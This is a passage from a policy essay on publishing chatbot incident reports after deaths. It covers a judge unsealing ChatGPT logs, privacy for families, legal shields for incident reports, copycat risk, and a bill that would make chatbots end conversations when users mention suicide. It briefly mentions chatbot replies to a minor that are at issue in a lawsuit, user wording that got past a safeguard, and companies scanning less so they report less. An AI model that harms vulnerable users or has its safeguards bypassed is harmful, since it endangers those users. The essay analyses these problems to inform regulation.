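Chats contain private information about people who never agreed to share it, including relatives, friends and therapists. In a town of about 2,400 people, removing a name does little to hide who someone is. Corley rejected OpenAI's privacy arguments for sealing Van Rootselaar's logs, partly because more than a month had passed without anyone in British Columbia asserting a privacy interest, and the province opposed the sealing.

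The judge's ruling concerns court records, which Americans generally have a right to see, so it doesn't settle what a regulator should publish. The regulator needs the full log, but the public mostly needs the coded answers. Families should also be able to object before the regulator publishes any quotation. Even the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who are suing partly over what ChatGPT wrote, asked the judge to remove passages with possible sexual content. She refused because ChatGPT's replies to someone who had said she was a minor were central to the case.

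Companies will worry that a frank report would lose them a lawsuit. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. American law offers a stronger precedent, since people suing over a plane crash cannot use the official accident investigators' report as evidence. A chatbot law could give incident reports the same protection and still let families' lawyers use the logs and internal emails. Protecting those records too would be a mistake, because the families would lose their best evidence.

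Publicity could also lead to imitation. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found in a 2020 meta-analysis that suicides rose by 13 per cent after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and that suicides by the same method rose by 30 per cent when the coverage named the method. They found no clear effect from general reporting about suicide, so a dry public entry that omits the method is probably safe. It should also omit the wording that got a user past a safeguard. Corley's exception for weapons and explosives follows similar logic.

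The hardest objection is that people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect someone to read what they write. A report filed after a death can't bring the police to that user's door, so it should frighten people less than a policy of calling the police. But a company that must report what it flags has an incentive to scan less so that it flags less. Heavy penalties could have the opposite effect. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue would push companies to do more than the law requires.

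Under the bill, a chatbot would also have to end the conversation as soon as a user expressed suicidal thoughts and direct them to a service where they could talk to a person. That could save someone in Zane Shamblin's position, but others might learn to avoid the subject, and software would have to read every message to apply the rule. Nobody has yet measured how many people would say less. A regulator could find out by surveying users before and after such a rule took effect, and could ask those who had stopped mentioning suicide to a chatbot whether they had told anyone else.
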